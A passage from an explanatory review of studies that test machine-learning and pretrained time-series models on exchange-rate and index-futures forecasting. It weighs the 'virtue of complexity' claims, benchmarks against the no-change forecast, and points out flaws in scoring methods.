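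Hindsight is a harder problem. Nobody could have run this model in 1995, because the elastic net was published in 2005, the volatility measure in 2012 and the policy-uncertainty indices in 2016. The researchers also knew, when they chose to include volatility, that it had coincided with the carry trade's losses. They report that alternatives such as random forests and separate models for each currency did worse, but this supports their design only if they chose it before seeing those results. Their data stop almost six years before the date of the paper, and the roughly 70 months in between would make a cleaner test, though a short one.

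### Random features and the "virtue of complexity"

If a neural network can find relationships that a simple regression misses, a model with thousands of coefficients might find more. In 2024 Bryan Kelly, Semyon Malamud and Kangying Zhou argued that such models do find more, and called this the virtue of complexity. They used a method called random Fourier features to forecast share returns. Kilic (2026) applied the same method to exchange rates in *Virtue or Mirage*.

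The method turns a few predictors into thousands. Suppose inflation is 1 point higher abroad than at home and the interest rate is 0.5 points higher. A computer draws a random weight for each, say 0.8 and −0.3, and the weighted sum is 0.65. It multiplies this by a constant, here 2, to get 1.3. The sine and cosine of 1.3 are two new predictors, 0.96 and 0.27. Repeating this 6,000 times with new random weights gives 12,000 predictors. A regression on all of them can represent almost any smooth relationship between the original predictors and the return, because sines and cosines can approximate almost any smooth curve.

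With more coefficients than months of data, countless combinations fit the past perfectly. Ridge regression chooses among them by minimising

sum of squared errors + λ × sum of squared coefficients

A larger penalty λ makes the coefficients smaller. If λ is huge, every forecast is close to zero, which is nearly the same as forecasting no change. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou argue that weak signals may be spread thinly over many features. In their account, a larger model picks up more of these signals while the penalty limits the noise, so performance keeps improving as the model grows.

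Stefan Nagel objected in 2025 that in short samples the method's forecast is a weighted average of the past returns in the training data, with more weight on months whose predictors resemble today's. Economic predictors change slowly, so those are mostly the latest months. Using the model therefore amounts to betting that recent moves will continue and varying the size of the bet with volatility, which a trader could do without 12,000 features.

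Daniel Buncic traced the steady improvement with model size to two choices in the original study: leaving the constant term out of the regression and combining results from different random draws in an unusual way. When he changed both, simpler models often did best. Kelly and Malamud replied that complexity helps only when predictive information is spread over many minor patterns rather than concentrated in a few dominant ones.

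Kilic tested the idea on eight currencies against the US dollar, including the Canadian dollar. He took one set of four predictors from the monetary models that Meese and Rogoff tested, and another set of seven from Taylor rules. For each set, he compared an ordinary regression with the 12,000-feature model, trained on the latest 12, 60 or 120 months.

The complex model did much better than ordinary regression. With 12 months of data and the Taylor-rule predictors, its R² for the Canadian dollar was −7.7%, against −626% for the regression, which had to estimate seven coefficients from twelve observations. But both did worse than a forecast of no change, which would have scored zero. With 60 months of data, the penalty left the complex model's 12,000 coefficients with about as much freedom as three ordinary ones, so most of its apparent skill came from keeping its forecasts close to no change.

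With the Taylor-rule predictors, the complex model beat the no-change forecast on the Clark-West test for the Australian dollar, the Swiss franc and the yen. With 60 months of training data, its R² for these currencies was 1.1%, 0.7% and 1.5%, and adding an intercept did not remove the gains. But the average R² over all eight currencies was negative, and it stayed at or below zero whatever penalty Kilic tried.

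He also estimated how large the penalty should be. In Kelly, Malamud and Zhou's theory the best value is

best penalty = (number of features ÷ number of months) ÷ average squared true coefficient

For the currency data, Kilic could not distinguish the average squared coefficient from zero. The formula then gives a penalty at least a trillion times larger than the one used for shares, so the model in effect forecasts no change.

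Kilic also tested a trading strategy that bet in proportion to each forecast. With 120 months of training data and the Taylor-rule predictors, an equal-weighted portfolio of the currencies had a Sharpe ratio close to 0.40. The portfolio's returns were no longer significant when he added an intercept to the models. Without one, the other coefficients had to account for each currency's average rise or fall, and the strategy had mostly profited from that drift. With the intercept, only the Canadian dollar with the monetary predictors still gave a significant trading result in the tests using 60 or 120 months of data. One significant result among so many combinations of currency, predictors and model is not strong evidence of forecasting ability.

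### Why the two currency studies disagree

Kilic points out that Filippou and colleagues changed the predictors and the method at the same time, so their result doesn't show how much the method's complexity contributes. Their table gives a partial answer. When they used only the ten country predictors, even the elastic net failed on average, which agrees with Kilic's finding that a better method can't produce good forecasts from standard fundamentals. They succeeded by adding data on the state of the currency market, which Kilic deliberately left out.

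Filippou and colleagues also had far more data for each coefficient because they fitted one model to all the currencies together. Even their first forecast was based on about 1,500 observations, compared with 12 to 120 in each of Kilic's regressions. Their forecasts were less accurate when they fitted each currency separately.

The two studies also had their forecasting success with different currencies. The yen was one of Kilic's three successes but the weakest currency for Filippou and colleagues, whose best currency, the pound, was not among Kilic's successes. If both had found a lasting relationship between fundamentals and the dollar, one would expect more overlap. For the Canadian dollar, neither study found a statistically significant improvement over the no-change forecast.

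### Models trained in advance on other series

A researcher with only a few hundred monthly observations might instead use a model trained on other data. Many time-series foundation models can forecast a new series without further training, which researchers call zero-shot use.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, compared six pretrained models with three models trained on each dataset and four classical methods. All the test data date from 1 January 2026 or later, after every model was released, so none could have memorised the answers. The pretrained models did best in five of the seven groups of series, which covered Wikipedia page views, weather and air quality. A classical method did best on Danish electricity data.

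Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested 13 methods on 29 daily exchange rates and found no statistically significant differences in accuracy. The best pretrained model, Chronos-2, had a scaled error of 2.390 over 14 days, compared with 2.405 for a benchmark that repeats the last seven values. That benchmark is easier to beat than the no-change forecast, which repeats only the latest value and should have an average absolute error about 18% smaller on a random walk. But the test could not have detected a small advantage, because it used just one set of forecasts for exchange rates that tend to move together.

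Moghadasi and Ghaderi also looked for what the successful groups had in common, and found that seasonal patterns did not explain the success. The largest gain, an error 28% lower than the best classical method's, was on weekly Wikipedia page views, and page views make up most of the data on which Google trained its TimesFM models. TimesFM's lead over the rival Chronos models was also larger on Wikipedia data than elsewhere. Moghadasi and Ghaderi conclude that a model may do well because it was trained on many similar series, even if its training data did not include the test period.

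### Training on financial data

If familiarity with financial data helps, a model trained on it should forecast markets better. Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025), in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, tested this on daily share returns from 94 countries and regions over 34 years. They used public models as released, gave them extra training on financial data (fine-tuning), or trained the same kinds of model from scratch on financial data available up to each year.

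The table shows the results for American shares with 512 days of input history. CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, was the best conventional model in the comparison. The Sharpe ratios, calculated before trading costs, are for a portfolio that each day buys the shares with the highest forecasts and bets against those with the lowest.

| Model | Out-of-sample R² | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
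| Chronos, as released | −1.37% | 2.92 |
| Chronos, fine-tuned | −1.89% | 0.07 or less |
| Chronos, trained from scratch on financial data | below CatBoost's | 5.42 |
| CatBoost | −0.03% | 6.39 |

Training from scratch brought Chronos's performance close to CatBoost's. Rahimikia and colleagues trained a version of TimesFM on worldwide returns and company characteristics, and it reached a Sharpe ratio of 7.62, higher than CatBoost's.

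These high Sharpe ratios are possible with a hit rate of only about 51% because the portfolio spreads its bets over many shares, so luck largely averages out. A trader who matched the from-scratch Chronos model's 51.4% hit rate while betting once a day on a single currency pair would have a Sharpe ratio of about 0.3 to 0.5 before costs. The share portfolio also trades every day. When Rahimikia and colleagues deducted trading costs of 40 basis points, every model in their cost tables lost money, though some still made a profit at 20 basis points.

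Marconi (2025), *Time Series Foundation Models for Multivariate Financial Time Series Forecasting*, found that pretraining reduced the amount of data needed. When trained on limited financial data, a small pretrained model called Tiny Time Mixers did 25% to 50% better than the same network without pretraining. The tasks included forecasting the volatility of the euro against the US dollar, but not the direction of any exchange rate. Specialised models matched or beat the pretrained one in two of the three tasks.

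### 160 combinations and no winner

*Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns* (Upadhyay, 2026) is the most tightly controlled of these tests. It uses futures on two American share indices, the Nasdaq-100 and the S&P 500. These futures are about as liquid as a major currency pair and similarly hard to predict. Upadhyay fixed the models, the test periods and the definition of success in a written plan before scoring any forecasts. He recorded the plan in local logs, not in an outside registry.

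Five pretrained models forecast returns 5, 30, 60 and 120 minutes ahead. Each received the data in four forms: prices, returns, returns adjusted for recent volatility, and returns measured each time a set number of contracts had traded. This gave 160 combinations of model, input, horizon and market. A combination counted as a success only if its average absolute error was at least 0.5% smaller than the no-change forecast's, with a 95% interval that excluded equal errors.

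All 160 combinations failed on the main test period, January 2025 to spring 2026, doing worse than the no-change forecast by margins from 0.7% to a factor of 139. Hansen's test, which allows for the number of attempts, gave a p-value of 1.000 in both markets. The 120 combinations that Upadhyay tried on data from September and October 2026 also failed.

Forecasts can get the direction right and still have large errors if they are too big. Upadhyay checked for this on earlier development data by multiplying each set of forecasts by the number that, in hindsight, gave it the lowest error. Even then, the lowest error was only 0.35% below that of the no-change forecast, which fell short of his threshold, and the forecasts contained almost no information about direction. The models also forecast moves of about the same size when he gave the returns random signs.

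Kronos, a model trained on more than 12 billion records of market prices, did no better. On the Nasdaq development data, its average error 30 minutes ahead was 72% larger than the no-change forecast's, and fine-tuning increased the error further. When Kronos was trained from scratch on Nasdaq data, its error was still about 10% larger than the no-change forecast's. So learning from financial data helped here too, but did not produce a useful forecast.

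Kronos appeared to have some skill at ranking daily returns. On the main test period, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.116 with the ranking of the next day's Nasdaq returns, with a p-value of 1.5%. Trading one small contract on its forecasts would have earned $4,682, compared with $13,587 from always holding the contract. The correlation disappeared in the later data. It reappeared strongly for the S&P 500, where the trades also beat the benchmarks, but Upadhyay declined to claim success because this was one of four results he examined after the main test had failed.

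Upadhyay cites a 2026 study by Kamil Konat and Grzegorz Sarwas in which four pretrained models also did not outperform the random walk on 19 bond and currency instruments.

### A score that rewards a useless rule

Some papers judge a model by how well its forecasts rank returns rather than by the size of its errors. If a model makes twelve forecasts in a day, for example, the researcher ranks the forecasts, ranks the returns that followed, calculates the correlation between the two rankings, and averages it over many days. Kronos scored +0.188 on this measure for 30-minute forecasts, which looks impressive.

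A rule that always predicts the price will move back to its average over the last 400 minutes scored +0.348, and +0.604 for two-hour forecasts. But when Upadhyay ranked the forecasts from all days together, the rule's correlation with returns was slightly negative.

A simple example shows why. A price moves up or down by 1 on the toss of a coin, and two forecasts are made each day. The rule ranks the moment with the lower price above the other. If the first move is up, the rule ranks the first moment higher. The return after the first moment was +1 and the return after the second is +1 or −1, so the ranking is either tied or right. If the first move is down, the rule ranks the second moment higher. The first return was −1, so the second can't be lower, and the ranking is again tied or right. The rule is never wrong, even though the price is a random walk.

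Nobody could trade on this. At the first moment, the trader doesn't know whether the second price will be higher or lower, and the ranking depends on that comparison. For *n* forecasts a day, each covering the next move only, Upadhyay derives the expected covariance between the negative of the price and the following return:

expected covariance = σ² × (n − 1) ÷ (2n)

where σ² is the variance of one move. It would be zero if the measure were fair. In real data, giving every one-minute return a random sign left about 95% of the useless rule's score intact. A positive ranking score within each day is therefore meaningful only if it is clearly higher than the score on randomised data.

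### Signals planted on purpose

If every forecaster fails a test, the test may be unable to detect skill. To check this, Upadhyay planted a signal in artificial data. He kept the sizes of the real one-minute moves but set their directions so that each move had a fixed probability of repeating the last one's direction. He used eleven such histories of 2,000 forecasts each and counted how often each forecaster passed a test with three conditions, on absolute error, squared error and ranking.

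The "oracle" in the table is given the process that generated the data. The simple regression was trained on other data from the same process, which gives it an advantage over the two pretrained models.

| Market and horizon | Chance that a move repeats | Oracle | Simple regression | TiRex | Chronos-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq, 5 minutes | 70% | 10 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 |
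| Nasdaq, 5 minutes | 80% | 11 of 11 | 11 of 11 | 3 of 11 | 0 of 11 |
| S&P 500, 5 minutes | 80% | 11 of 11 | 11 of 11 | 6 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| Nasdaq, 30 minutes | 80% | 10 of 11 | 4 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 |

The pretrained models detected part of the strongest signal at five minutes, typically achieving a third to a half of the oracle's reduction in error, but did not detect it at 30 minutes. A simple regression found it far more reliably. A signal this strong would be very surprising in a real market.

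The test can also miss small edges, as Upadhyay acknowledges. When moves repeated less than about 60% of the time, even the oracle rarely passed. The test would therefore have missed an edge of one or two percentage points, which is about as much as anyone could hope for in a liquid market. He also calculated how much a trader might have earned by following each model's forecasts of direction. In 60% of the Nasdaq combinations and 29% of the S&P 500 ones, the upper end of the 95% interval for profit was larger than the cost of trading. The results therefore rule out large, consistent skill but not a small, profitable edge.

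### Hourly forecasts from central-bank news

Models that use only prices lack the news that moves exchange rates. Kodeih, Alnaggar and Cevik (2026), in *Forecasting Intraday USD/CAD Exchange Rate with News-Derived Monetary-Policy Signals*, gave tree-based models 927 articles about the Federal Reserve and the Bank of Canada. A language model labelled each article by whether it pointed to higher or lower interest rates. The tree-based models forecast the US dollar against the Canadian dollar 1 to 24 hours ahead, using data from June 2024 to June 2026.

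Every model predicted the level of the exchange rate less accurately than the no-change forecast. One hour ahead, the best model's error was more than eight times the no-change forecast's. In a separate test of direction, the hit rates were 63% to 67%, better than always predicting the more common direction. Kodeih and colleagues take this as evidence that central-bank news helps to predict direction.

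A simpler explanation is that the models learned when the market is closed. The researchers filled weekend hours with the last available rate and counted any period without a rise as "not up", so those hours can be predicted correctly from the calendar alone.

Suppose the market closes for 48 hours each week, and a rule answers "not up" when the market will stay closed for the whole forecast period and "up" at all other times. The share of rises in the test data is enough to estimate the rule's score. The table also gives balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate on rises and the hit rate on everything else. It is 50% for any rule that always gives the same answer.

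| Hours ahead | Hit rate, best model | Hit rate, calendar rule | Balanced accuracy, best model | Balanced accuracy, calendar rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.1% | 65.5% | 72.1% | 72.7% |
| 3 | 65.1% | 65.8% | 69.8% | 72.2% |
| 8 | 66.6% | 66.6% | 70.5% | 71.1% |
| 24 | 63.2% | 66.0% | 62.6% | 65.2% |

The calendar rule does about as well as the models at every horizon, and better at 24 hours. Its choice of "up" during open hours benefits from hindsight, because the US dollar rose more often than it fell in the test data. If the rule used a coin toss for those hours instead, it would still be right about 64% of the time one hour ahead. The similar accuracy doesn't prove that the models used the closed hours, but unchanged recent prices would have made those hours easy to recognise. Kodeih and colleagues could settle the question by scoring only the hours when the market was open.
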